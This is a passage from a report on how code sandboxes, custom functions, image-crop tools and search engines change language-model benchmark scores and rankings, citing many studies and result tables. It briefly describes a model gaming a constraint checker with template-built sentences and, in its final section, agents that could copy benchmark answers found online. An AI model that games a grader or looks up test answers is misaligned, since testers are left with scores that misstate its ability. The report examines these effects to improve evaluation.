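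The reversal between the two Qwen models is firmer. Qwen3-4B led by 20 points without the sandbox and trailed by 9 with it. Its trajectories suggest that it made little productive use of the sandbox. It took 23.7 turns per task on average, nearly twice as many as the other models, yet fewer than 3% of those turns contained a recognisable calculation, and fewer than 3% contained a file operation. Cheng and colleagues then trained it in the sandbox with reinforcement learning on general reading and reasoning tasks. Its average fell to 7 turns, its tool gain in mathematics went from −13.5 to +2.3, and its tool-free score rose by 5 points. Much of the original loss seems to have come from a lack of practice with the tools, which a tool-free test would not have revealed.

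### What the computer does for the model

A program can calculate exactly and check thousands of cases. In the mathematics runs, 43.4% of the stronger models' turns contained a computation such as a numerical solver or a long loop. Suppose a problem asks how many ways eight people can sit round a table if no two of three particular rivals may be neighbours. A contestant would seat the other five first, in 24 ways, and then place the rivals in three of the five gaps between them, in 60 ways, which makes 1,440. A program can get the same answer without the idea about the gaps, by listing all 5,040 seatings and counting the ones that qualify. AIME is meant to test that kind of idea and doesn't allow calculators, so here the program replaces the reasoning being tested.

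With code, a model can also check its answers before it submits them. In one instruction-following task, the model had to write three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no word in common. This is hard for language models because they process text as tokens, which are often whole words, rather than as individual letters. The model wrote a short program to count characters and compare words. The sentences in its first attempt had 90, 95 and 91 characters, and two of them shared the word "the". It then combined sentence templates automatically and found 363 sets that met every condition.

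If the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model follows instructions, letting the model count with a program removes an obstacle, much as a word processor does for a human writer. But the benchmark's scoring program checks only the constraints, so sentences assembled from templates can get full marks even if they read badly. A model with code can therefore raise its score by sacrificing good prose, in a way that would be difficult without code.

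With a sandbox, long documents sit in a folder instead of filling the prompt, so the model can search for a keyword and open only the lines around it. In one case, the model searched competition reports for the word "infringement", opened the relevant lines and wrote a script to match infringements with industries. Qwen3-Coder's token use fell from about 103,000 per question to 13,000 with the sandbox. Its score barely changed, and the other models' scores rose by between half a point and 6.2 points.

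When a model searches the documents by keyword, the test measures whether it can guess the right search terms. It no longer measures long-context understanding, at least if that means holding 100,000 tokens in mind and connecting distant parts of them. Keyword search works well when the documents use the expected word, but it can miss a passage that makes the same point in other words. The benchmark's questions were chosen to require reasoning across documents, so searching alone should not be enough, but the skill being measured has still changed.

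Cheng and colleagues also ran the models in the sandbox with the documents left in the prompt. Claude scored 11.9% that way and 61.8% with the documents in files. With the documents in the prompt and no sandbox, it scored 60.5%, so the gap between the two sandbox scores overstates the benefit of files. The 11.9% score was probably so low because Claude ran short of tokens. A whole run could use at most 131,072, and the documents took up around 100,000 of them before the model had done anything. Three of the seven models scored slightly lower with the documents in files than in the prompt.

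Finally, the model can install specialist software. One chemistry question gave only the names of some compounds and asked about the molecules' properties. The model tried to install a chemistry library, but a version conflict stopped it. It then installed Java and downloaded OPSIN, a program that converts chemical names into structures, and had a structure by turn 18. In chemistry, the stronger models tried to get something from outside the sandbox in 18.4% of their turns, the highest share of any subject.

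A professional chemist would use such software too. If a question is meant to test knowledge of the properties, OPSIN just saves the work of converting the name, but if it is meant to test whether someone can read chemical names, OPSIN does the tested task. The score also depends on what the tester permits. In an offline sandbox, the same model could have used only the software already installed, so a chemistry score from one sandbox may not carry over to another. With internet access, a model might also find the test's answers online. To guard against this, Cheng and colleagues rephrased the problems and read a sample of trajectories.

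### Why access to code is not enough

The drop in Qwen3-4B's score raises the question of whether a model has to learn to use code before it benefits from having it. Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*. They compared four ordinary models, which reply without a long chain of reasoning, each with a reasoning model from the same developer. The ordinary models could use a Python environment for up to ten steps. In a second version, called CodeAdapt, they also got two worked examples in the prompt.

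The models produced these examples themselves. Each model attempted five practice problems several times. The procedure then showed the model its better solutions, one at a time, as it tried the other practice problems. The two solutions that helped most became the examples. The models received no further training, and the preparation cost less than $25 per model for all eight tasks.

Averaged over the four models and eight tasks, the scores were as follows.

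| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no code | 46.6 |
| Ordinary model with code | 48.3 |
| Ordinary model with code and two examples | 66.5 |
| Reasoning model, no code | 61.9 |

Code alone added less than two points, and it sharply lowered scores on some tasks. In Countdown, the model must find a sum that uses each of the numbers from 1 to 10 once and reaches a given target. Although a program is ideal for this, Qwen 3 30B's score fell from 94.7% to 37.9% when it received code. With the two examples, its score recovered to 87.4%.

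Zhang and colleagues also tested two of the models with examples but no code, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the code from that of the examples. DeepSeek V3 averaged 44.7 with neither, 50.6 with code, 50.1 with examples and 70.1 with both. Code alone added 5.9 points and examples alone added 5.4. Together they added 25.4, so 14.1 points, more than half of the gain, came from combining the tool with a demonstration of how to use it.

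The gain a model gets from a tool depends partly on the prompt, so it isn't a property of the model alone. A tester who writes a bare prompt and one who includes two good examples will report very different gains with the same model and tool. Developers who know their own models can also write better examples for them than an outsider could.

CodeAdapt beat the matching reasoning model in three of the four pairs. The reasoning models had no code execution, so the test compared two ways of improving a model, not two models under equal conditions. The reasoning models were clearly better at mathematics, averaging 71.8% on AIME problems from three years, compared with 48.8% for CodeAdapt. A program can check cases only after someone has put the problem in a form it can process, and the ordinary models often couldn't do that.

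*TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with newer models. It tested eight systems on the same mathematics questions with and without tools. With tools, the average score fell by 2 to 3 points on two sets of easier problems and hardly changed on Omni-MATH, a set of 500 olympiad-level problems. Even so, GPT-5.4's Omni-MATH score dropped from 68.4% to 60.0% with tools, while GPT-5's rose slightly from 63.8% to 64.6%. GPT-5.4 therefore went from leading GPT-5 by 4.6 points to trailing it by 4.6. That 9.2-point swing is about twice its standard error, so it is only suggestive.

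These results are hard to reconcile with the gains of 4 to 10 points that the leading models made on AIME in LLM-in-Sandbox. The problems and harnesses differ. Cheng and colleagues told the model to compute its answer and gave it up to 100 turns in a full Linux machine. Li and colleagues conclude that a tool helps when it addresses what limits the model on the task. Code helps when the arithmetic is hard, but if the hard part is setting up the problem, it may only lead the model to write a wrong program whose output looks authoritative.

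### Who wrote the tools?

A command line is the same for every model, but many agents also get functions written for a particular job. On a website, one call to a search function can replace a series of clicks and keystrokes. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of giving such functions to agents that could already operate a browser. It tested them on WebArena, a set of imitation websites that includes a shop, a discussion forum and a map. People had written the functions in one of the three frameworks studied, and a language model had written them in the other two.

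The table gives the tool gain in percentage points of tasks completed.

| Model using the tools | Written by people | Written by GPT-5-mini | Written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +13.4 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | +19.6 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | +12.4 | +4.2 | +2.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +16.5 | +2.1 | −2.4 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | +14.6 | +4.9 | −0.7 |

Every model did much better with functions written by people, which gave direct access to the websites' own systems. Functions written by a model mainly helped models that were clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. GPT-5 was stronger than both models that wrote functions, and it did slightly worse with theirs. On the forum, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 38.6% to 43.0% with functions written by GPT-5, but fell to 33.3% with functions it wrote itself. Lou and colleagues describe this as the stronger model passing some of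 its ability on to the weaker one.

Giving every model the same tools can therefore still favour some models. In the framework with GPT-5-mini's functions, GPT-5 led GPT-5-nano by 28.5 points without tools. With tools, the lead fell to 22.3 points, partly because GPT-5-nano was then using the larger GPT-5-mini. A reader who saw only the scores with tools would underestimate the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano.

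Adding tools increased token use in all three frameworks. The framework with human-written functions offered an average of 437 per website, and its agents took more steps with them than without, because they first had to search the list and read the descriptions. In a test with a tight budget, a large toolbox could hurt a model more than it helps. The functions GPT-4o wrote were often too specific to be useful, and agents never called a large share of them.

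### Cropping, zooming and measuring pictures

The effect of image tools on scores varies the most, from large gains to none. A model usually receives a large image at reduced resolution, so small print may be illegible. A crop tool cuts out a region and returns it at higher resolution.

*VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this weakness with 300 questions about crowded street scenes, bookshelves, maps and document scans. In 99% of them, the decisive detail covers no more than 1% of the picture. Nine models scored between 8% and 18% without the crop tool and between 11% and 56% with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 16.3% to 56.0%, while Doubao-Seed-1.8, which had been first without the tool at 17.9%, reached 31.8% and came fourth. Tools had narrowed the gaps between models on Chartography, but here they widened them, because without the crop tool nearly every model was at the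 bottom of the scale and the test could hardly distinguish them.

The tool also turned some right answers wrong, which the net gain doesn't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 129 questions right with the tool that it had missed without it, but missed 15 that it had got right. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 75 and 20. GPT-5.4 gained less even though it made 11 crops per question to Gemini's 4, because it was worse at finding the right place to crop and at stopping when it should.

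Chen and colleagues reran the test with a tool that returned black rectangles of the correct size, to check that the gains came from the content of the crops. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 12.0%, below its score with no tool. On V\*, an older and widely used test of the same skill, all nine models still scored between 76% and 87% with black crops, so a high V\* score "with tools" may depend little on the tools.

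Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, applied a similar control to six open models on five tests. Allowing the models to crop and zoom changed accuracy by −3.7 to +21.3 points. The team then secretly replaced each crop a model requested with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the picture. These are the results on HR-Bench-8K, a test with very large images.

| Model | No tool (%) | Real crops (%) | Random crops (%) |
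|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 72.6 | 72.0 | 70.4 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 64.0 | 68.2 | 66.1 |
| Thyme | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.1 |
| Mini-o3 | 67.4 | 73.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.7 | 79.5 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9 | 75.3 | 46.6 |

Thyme scored almost 5 points higher with the cropping tool, and it kept the full gain when the tool returned the wrong part of the picture. The gain therefore didn't come from what the crops showed. It could have come from the different prompt or the extra tokens in the run with tools. Medical trials account for a similar placebo effect by giving a control group something that looks like the treatment. Comparisons with and without tools need the same kind of control but almost never include one.

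Mini-o3 and the two Qwen models did depend on the crops, but less than their collapse in accuracy suggests. They often identified the crop as wrong and kept requesting new ones until they had used up their calls. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at that point, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below the score with real crops.

Cropping is the simplest image tool, and a fuller set can raise scores further, though not on every test. In *Rethinking Multi-Image Re-Representation in Multi-Image Understanding* (2026), one model answered questions about groups of pictures, first with only a crop tool, then with a full set of visual tools. The full set raised its score from 53.9% to 63.3% on MosaicBench but lowered it from 58.3% to 57.2% on MMIU. A model can also process a picture in code. *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 30 kinds of task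 that call for computation on the pixels, such as undoing a permutation or measuring a signal. GPT-5.6 Luna scored below 30% in language alone, 43.0% with Python, and 66.6% with Python and a set of skills it had built up from earlier tasks. As with CodeAdapt, knowing how to use the tool raised the score about as much as the tool itself did, or more.

The gain from an image tool depends so heavily on the test that a single figure means little. Google said code execution improved Gemini 3 Flash's results by 5 to 10% across various vision benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind gives Gemini 3 Flash the ability to actively explore images*. The same model gained 33 points on VisualNeedle with only a crop tool.

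### Image limits and text-only models

How much a crop tool raises a score depends partly on how much detail the tester removed from the images beforehand. Chen and colleagues compressed the images before the models saw them, so the tool restored some of the lost detail. If one provider accepts larger images than another, its model starts with more detail and will tend to gain less from the tool, even if it is no better at interpreting images.

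The same applies to the viewer in GDPval-AA, which shrinks every picture to at most one megapixel. VisualNeedle's pictures average about 7.5 megapixels. In a picture of that size, a shop sign that covers a thousandth of the area has about 7,500 pixels. Shrinking the picture leaves the sign with 1,000, which may be too few to read. An agent with a command line can avoid this by cropping the picture to the sign before opening it, since the viewer doesn't shrink a file that small. An apparent difference in vision between two models may therefore partly reflect whether they crop first.

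A text-only model can't use an image viewer, but in a sandbox it can use code to extract information from a picture. It can run text recognition or write a program that finds and measures the coloured bars in a chart. Measuring bars this way works for a clean chart, but the approach fails for a photograph whose contents the model must first recognise. A text-only model can therefore look more capable with images on a test that allows tools than on one that doesn't, if the images are mostly text and charts.

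How much an agent's score drops without screenshots also depends on its other tools, since an agent that can query the website's own database has less need to see the page. Lou and colleagues removed the screenshots from some of their web agents and left them with the text of each page. In the framework with GPT-5-mini's functions, an agent running GPT-5 without those functions lost 6.0 points on a shop's administration site and 9.7 on the forum. In the framework with human-written functions, removing screenshots lowered the scores on these sites by 7.1 and 3.8 points when the agent had only a browser, and by 2.2 and 1.0 points once it had the functions.

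When a vision model beats a text-only model in a sandbox, the lead may come from better reasoning or from its image viewer. Rerunning the vision model on the same tasks with the viewer switched off could show which. If it still leads by the same margin, the viewer contributed little. If the lead disappears, the text-only model may be just as good for someone whose files contain no pictures.

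## What does web search change, and how much depends on the search engine?

Web search can change what a question tests because it brings in new material, whereas code and image tools help an agent work on material it already has. AA-Omniscience asks for obscure facts, such as the locality that supplied the jazz band in a Karen Russell short story. A model without search has to rely on memory, while one with search has to think of a query that leads to the right page, notice the answer there and decide whether to trust it.

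In the Intelligence Index, AA-Omniscience runs without search. To compare search services, Artificial Analysis asks 600 of its private questions with search. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gets 38% right without search and between 56% and 73% with it, depending on the service. This comparison counts only accuracy and ignores whether the model responds that it doesn't know. According to Artificial Analysis, a model with search results tends to answer every time.

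### From recalling to finding

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, is probably the best-known test of finding information. It has 1,266 questions about hard-to-find facts, each with a short answer that is easy to check (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *BrowseComp-Plus*). The question writers started with an answer and then wrote a set of clues to it. One question of this type asks for a structure in eastern Australia that people can visit on foot, is over 50 metres long, was rebuilt in 2016, hosts a yearly dinner, once had a different use, and is visible from a similar structure.

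Searching for all the clues at once will probably find nothing. The agent might guess that the structure is a pier and look for piers rebuilt in 2016. It must then check the other clues, reject any pier that doesn't fit them all, and decide how long to keep looking. The answer is Shorncliffe Pier in Brisbane, which takes a few minutes to check once somebody suggests it.

Most of the difficulty is in finding the right pages. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the pages it needed for a set of BrowseComp questions, it answered 93.5% correctly. When it had to find them in a collection of about 100,000 pages, it answered 14.6% correctly with a simple search engine and 35.4% with a better one.

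Persistence also affects the score. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B made about 2 searches per question at its lowest reasoning setting and scored 13.4%. At its highest setting, it made about 24 and scored 34.6%. It also reasoned for longer at that setting, so the extra searches may not explain the whole gain.

The agent also has to judge its sources. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) ran a GPT-5.4 agent on 100 hard questions with three search services. On 21 to 28 of the questions, depending on the service, at least one search result contradicted the correct answer.

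Search helps most with obscure facts that somebody has published. It raises GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on BrowseComp from 17% to at least 59%. Search helps much less when a question mainly requires reasoning. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), tools added only 6 to 9 points to the scores of MiniMax M2.5, Seed 2.0 and Kimi-K2.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, while MiniMax gained 28.5 points on BrowseComp. Search matters most for facts newer than a model's training data, because without it the model can only guess.

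### One model with eleven search services

The Search Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), launched in August, isolates the effect of the search service by having GPT-5.6 Luna, at medium reasoning, answer the same questions with each service. The model always runs in Stirrup, with only the search, fetch and finish tools. It has 25 turns, with no limit on tool calls within them, and scores zero on a question if it runs out of turns before submitting an answer. Each search returns up to ten results, and a filter removes known sources of leaked answers.

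The index is the plain average of three scores. BrowseComp contributes a hard subset of 200 questions and AA-Omniscience its 600. The third test, Google's DeepSearchQA, has 900 broad research questions, many of which require a complete list as the answer. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of listed items that are correct) with recall R (the share of correct items that the agent listed):

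F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the full answer has ten items and the agent lists eight, six of them correct, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. The agent loses credit for stopping too early and for adding wrong items.

These were the results at launch. The cost covers both the searches and the model's tokens.

| Search service | Index | DeepSearchQA | BrowseComp | AA-Omniscience | Cost per task |
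|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel (advanced) | 75 | 81 | 77 | 67 | $0.084 |
| Exa (auto) | 74 | 78 | 74 | 70 | $0.13 |
| Firecrawl | 73 | 74 | 74 | 73 | $0.075 |
| Parallel (basic) | 73 | 79 | 73 | 68 | $0.11 |
| Exa (fast) | 68 | 76 | 61 | 69 | $0.16 |
| You.com | 68 | 63 | 74 | 66 | $0.13 |
| Parallel (turbo) | 67 | 70 | 75 | 56 | $0.060 |
| Keenable (pro) | 67 | 70 | 66 | 65 | $0.097 |
| Keenable (realtime) | 67 | 70 | 64 | 66 | $0.091 |
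| Tavily (basic) | 66 | 74 | 59 | 64 | $0.19 |
| Brave | 65 | 62 | 67 | 65 | $0.15 |
| No search | 33 | 45 | 17 | 38 | $0.003 |

Even the weakest search service roughly doubled the index, so having search matters more than which service provides it. The choice of service still changed the index by 10 points and the BrowseComp score by 18. With 200 questions, each BrowseComp score has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between services are unreliable, but the gap between Parallel's advanced service and Tavily is too large to be due to chance alone.

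No search service ranked first on every benchmark. Parallel's turbo service came second on BrowseComp but last on AA-Omniscience, and Firecrawl came first on AA-Omniscience but only joint fifth on DeepSearchQA. Differences in the results each engine returns may help explain this. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that engines built for AI agents usually return fewer than 30 results per query. The results often come from a few websites, which differ from one engine to another.

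The format of the results may also matter. The model sees each service's response in its original form, so some services give it longer extracts than others. Brave's ordinary web search scored 65, and its LLM Context service, which Artificial Analysis had also tested by the end of August, scored 75. You.com scored 68 with ordinary snippets and 74 with a setting that returns highlights from the pages.

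Better search results also reduce the number of tokens a model uses. Luna used about 169,000 tokens per task with Parallel's advanced service, half as many as with the basic one. In a test with a tight token limit, a poor search engine could therefore lower a model's score both by failing to return the answer and by making the model run out of tokens.

Scores have risen since the launch. On 22 September, Perplexity's medium setting led with 80 on the index and 87 on BrowseComp, according to Artificial Analysis. Every result listed at that time came from a search service inside Stirrup. By 27 November, the highest score of any kind was 86, with 94 on BrowseComp, and the no-search baseline was still 33.

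The November leaderboard also includes one integrated entry, OpenAI Web Search, in which the search tool comes with its developer's own harness. Luna gets a single call to OpenAI's service, and OpenAI decides when and how often to search, outside the Stirrup loop and its 25-turn limit. A difference between this entry and the others could therefore come from the search engine or from OpenAI's harness. Excluding this entry, the best services score at least 83 on the index and at least 92 on BrowseComp.

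### Can the search engine change the order of the models?

The 18-point range on BrowseComp at launch came from a single model. When LiveBrowseComp tested four commercial models on BrowseComp with one shared engine and harness, their scores were within about 10 points of each other. The two ranges are only roughly comparable because the questions and harness differ from those in the Search Index. Still, when two developers report BrowseComp scores ten points apart and use different search engines, the engines could account for the whole gap.

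Chen and colleagues show how this can happen. They ran each model with two search engines over the same stored pages. BM25, a long-established method, matches keywords, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a neural network to match texts by meaning. The table shows the accuracy of these 2025 models on 830 questions.

| Model | Keyword engine (%) | Meaning-based engine (%) | Searches per question with keywords |
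|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 23.2 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 | 10.0 |

Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored within about a point of each other with either search engine. If Opus had used the keyword engine and Sonnet the better one, Sonnet would have appeared to lead by 21 points.

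Giving every model the same engine removes that problem, but the ranking can still depend on which engine they use. Gemini 2.5 Pro came third of the six with the keyword engine and last with the better one. It made the fewest searches with both, and its score rose only 9.7 points with the better engine, while the scores of the two Claude models and GPT-4.1 rose more than 20.

Newer models show a similar effect. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, tested combinations of models and search services. On one set of search questions, it reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 89.0% with Perplexity but 82.2% with Exa, slightly below the 82.4% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with Perplexity. The search service mattered less on two other tests OpenRouter ran. On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 5 scored 77.4% with Perplexity and 74.2% with Exa, and on DeepSearchQA, the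 results with Parallel and Perplexity differed by only half a point.

Selvam and Ghosh found almost no difference in accuracy. Their agent answered 25 of the 100 questions correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. But 100 questions are too few to rule out moderate differences. The 95% interval for Brave's result minus Firecrawl's runs from −10 to +8 questions, which includes the 8-point gap between Brave and Firecrawl on the Search Index.

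The agent also saw very different search results depending on the service, even though the totals were similar. Brave's results contained enough evidence for the right answer on 30 questions before the agent opened any page, compared with 16 for each of the others. Brave also supplied about three times as much text as Firecrawl. At least one of the three runs was correct on 44 questions, so the services often succeeded on different questions. Some of that variation would probably have appeared if the agent had used the same service three times.

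A model can do better or worse with its own developer's search service. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) compared such services with a shared harness on questions about recent news. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 16% higher with OpenAI's service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 42% lower with Anthropic's. These services are closed, so the cause could be the engine, the instructions, the search budget or how familiar the model is with the tool. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests of factual accuracy, gives every model the same search engine, Brave, because the results depend so heavily on the tool.

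GDPval-AA also uses Brave for every model. Brave's ordinary web search ranked last when the Search Index launched, and GDPval-AA shows the model only five results per search, half as many as the index does. Using the same engine for every model is fair in one sense, but it may favour models that keep searching when the first results are poor. GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4 by 40 points with the keyword engine and by 34 with the better one. The effect on GDPval-AA depends on how many tasks need the web, since the reference files supply much of the material.

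### Do agents search, or confirm what they already know?

An agent that answers the pier question correctly may have found Shorncliffe Pier through search, or it may have recalled the name immediately and searched only to confirm it. It gets full marks either way. LiveBrowseComp tries to separate finding an answer through search from recalling it, first with three experiments on existing benchmarks and then with new questions.

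The first experiment removed all tools and counted a question as solved if any of a model's four attempts was correct. MiniMax M2.5 still solved 44.5% of BrowseComp, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4%. The average across six models and four benchmarks was 38.9%. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, and others may come from copies of the benchmark in the training data, but many questions clearly didn't require search.

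In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models a search engine but removed every page that supported the correct answer. All six models did worse than they had with no tools. MiniMax's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and the average fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses and struggle when they find no confirmation.

Some of the remaining pages were similar to the right ones but didn't contain the answer, and these may also have lowered the scores by misleading the models. The experiment counts it as a failure when an agent drops a half-remembered answer because it can't find any support, even though many users would want the agent to do that.

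In the third experiment, the researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. More than half of the queries drew on the models' own reasoning and not on anything they had retrieved. When a search did return supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The second finding is more worrying than the first, because good human researchers also form a guess and then test it. A query about piers is a sensible step even if no search result has mentioned piers.

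The new benchmark has 335 questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the benchmark. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. The researchers left out widely reported events, which models might pick up late in training, and facts that could soon change. Three people then tried each question with web search, and the researchers dropped any question that at least one of them solved within 30 minutes.

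One question describes a software flaw disclosed in 2026 without naming it. The agent has to identify that flaw, find a similar one in an email marketing tool with a severity score exactly 0.7 points higher, and give the year of the second flaw (2020). A model may well know about the 2020 flaw, but it has to identify the 2026 flaw to work out which older one the question means.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The next table shows the average percentage of correct answers over four attempts with search, page visits and Python. All models used the same harness.

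| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| GLM-5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
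| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |

To check whether the new questions were harder, the researchers asked people who had not written any of them to solve questions from both benchmarks with web search. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, in similar amounts of time. The models' scores therefore probably fell because the models could no longer rely on memory.

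MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro score only a point apart on BrowseComp, but MiniMax could answer more than twice as many of those questions as DeepSeek without tools, and DeepSeek gained far more from search. On the recent questions, DeepSeek leads by 10 points. BrowseComp scores would therefore be little help to someone choosing between the two for an agent that follows this month's news.

The claim that the old rankings no longer predict the new ones is weaker. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two benchmarks, where 1 means the same order. Much of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, which rises from eleventh to sixth. Without it, the scores in the table give a correlation of 0.92. BrowseComp seems to rank most of these models reasonably well, but it overstates how good they are at finding information they don't already know.

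### Why a live-web result can't be rerun exactly

Questions about current information need up-to-date pages, which keep changing. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) recorded agents' calls to online services and later repeated 246 of the recorded runs without a model. Only 33% of the completed calls gave the same result. Almost all the others still worked but returned something different. Sources for software developers, which keep old versions, gave identical results 90% of the time, while searches of scholarly and government sources did so only 19% to 25% of the time. Rerunning a test would therefore affect some subjects much more than others.

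The judge in *EverydayBench* (2026) checks an agent's claims against the current version of the pages it cites, so an unchanged answer can lose points when those pages change. When the researchers judged the same saved answers again later, the average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. Fresh runs by the same agents showed no steady decline, and the agents' ranking stayed the same. Live tests can therefore compare models tested at the same time, but an old score is a poor baseline for a new model.

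Keeping better search records helps only up to a point. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search with images and text, gets Google results through an outside service that doesn't reveal which version of the ranking system is in use. Its researchers therefore save each query, the time, and the results in order, so others can check what an agent saw. But a new model will send different queries, and the record has no results for those. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that websites increasingly block automated visitors, so an agent may be unable to open a page that still exists.

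Storing the pages in advance avoids these problems and can change scores a great deal. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same harness on the live web and on saved copies of the tests' official reference pages.

| Test | Model | Live web (%) | Stored pages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0 | 78.5 |
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B | 24.5 | 59.0 |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6 | 68.3 |
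| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3 | 33.3 |

On the live web, agents ran into missing pages, blocked visits and text full of advertisements. Qwen3-30B processed 127,000 tokens per task there, compared with 17,000 when it used stored pages. The gaps between models also changed. Gemini's lead over Qwen shrank from 46.5 points to 19.5, while GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama grew from 4.3 points to 35. Zhu and colleagues point out that the web's instability isn't the only cause of these differences, because the stored collection also contained different and cleaner material.

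### What a fixed collection gives up

BrowseComp-Plus is the main fixed version of BrowseComp. To build it, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing evidence. The final set contains 830 of the 1,266 questions.

To make the search difficult, the team also had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, then added the pages Google returned for them. The final collection has 100,195 pages. Because every model searches the same pages, another team can repeat an experiment years later, or change only the search engine, as in the comparison of keyword and meaning-based search.

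The design makes the task easier in some ways because the evidence is always present and readable, whereas an agent on the open web doesn't know whether the answer is online. But in the main experiments, the agent sees only the first 512 tokens of each result and can't open the full page. With a tool for reading whole pages, GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

The selection of questions may also favor models that search the way o3 does. The team started with pages that o3 found, and about a third of the questions dropped out, some because o3 found no evidence or cited pages that the team couldn't download.

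A collection of 100,000 pages is also tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues added general web pages until the collection was nearly 100 times larger. With the better engine, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. They concluded that the larger collection didn't change their findings about which engines and agents work best. But the two models in this check scored at most about 10%, so it provides little evidence about strong agents.

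*CMASS* (2026) uses a much larger collection of 553 million pages, which NVIDIA selected for training language models. Nobody chose those pages to fit the questions, so searching them is closer to searching the web, but many questions no longer have an answer in the collection. According to *CORE* (2026), a BrowseComp-Plus question is kept only if automatic checks, a separate agent and human reviewers confirm that the collection supports every step of the reasoning. This probably excludes questions about the most obscure facts most often.

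Another approach is to search snapshots of the web from a given date. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, applies a hidden cutoff date to every search and page request. It checked for leaks by having a model forecast 150 events whose outcomes were already known. Using the snapshots, the model did about as well as the betting market had at the time. It beat the market when pages were only filtered by publication date, because pages with old dates can contain newer text. The snapshots don't restore the search engine's old ranking, and they slightly favour papers and software that became prominent only after the cutoff.

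Models can also answer some fixed questions from memory, the weakness that LiveBrowseComp exposed. Given four attempts, models could already answer between 20% and 45% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions with no tools, and this share is likely to grow as newer models learn more. A tester could save a large set of pages when writing new questions, and use both for a few months until models have learned the facts. Results from that period would be repeatable, but the tester would have to keep replacing both the questions and the pages.

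## What happens when the agent can look up the answers?

A model can encounter a benchmark's answers in two ways. Training contamination occurs when the model's training text includes the questions or answers. Search-time contamination occurs when an agent comes across them online during the test.

Training contamination is in the model itself, so it also raises scores without tools. The trajectory may show no sign of it, because the model just gives the right answer. Search-time contamination depends on the run, and the trajectory records the pages the agent opened, so a tester can block those pages and run the question again. But it can affect any model with a search tool, even one whose training ended before the benchmark existed.

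BrowseComp requires agents to find answers online, but the source of the answer matters. Suppose the question is what year a lighthouse was first lit. An agent that finds the year in a county archive has done the task, but it could submit the same year without doing the task by copying it from a page that lists the benchmark's questions and answers.

### Copies of the test on Hugging Face

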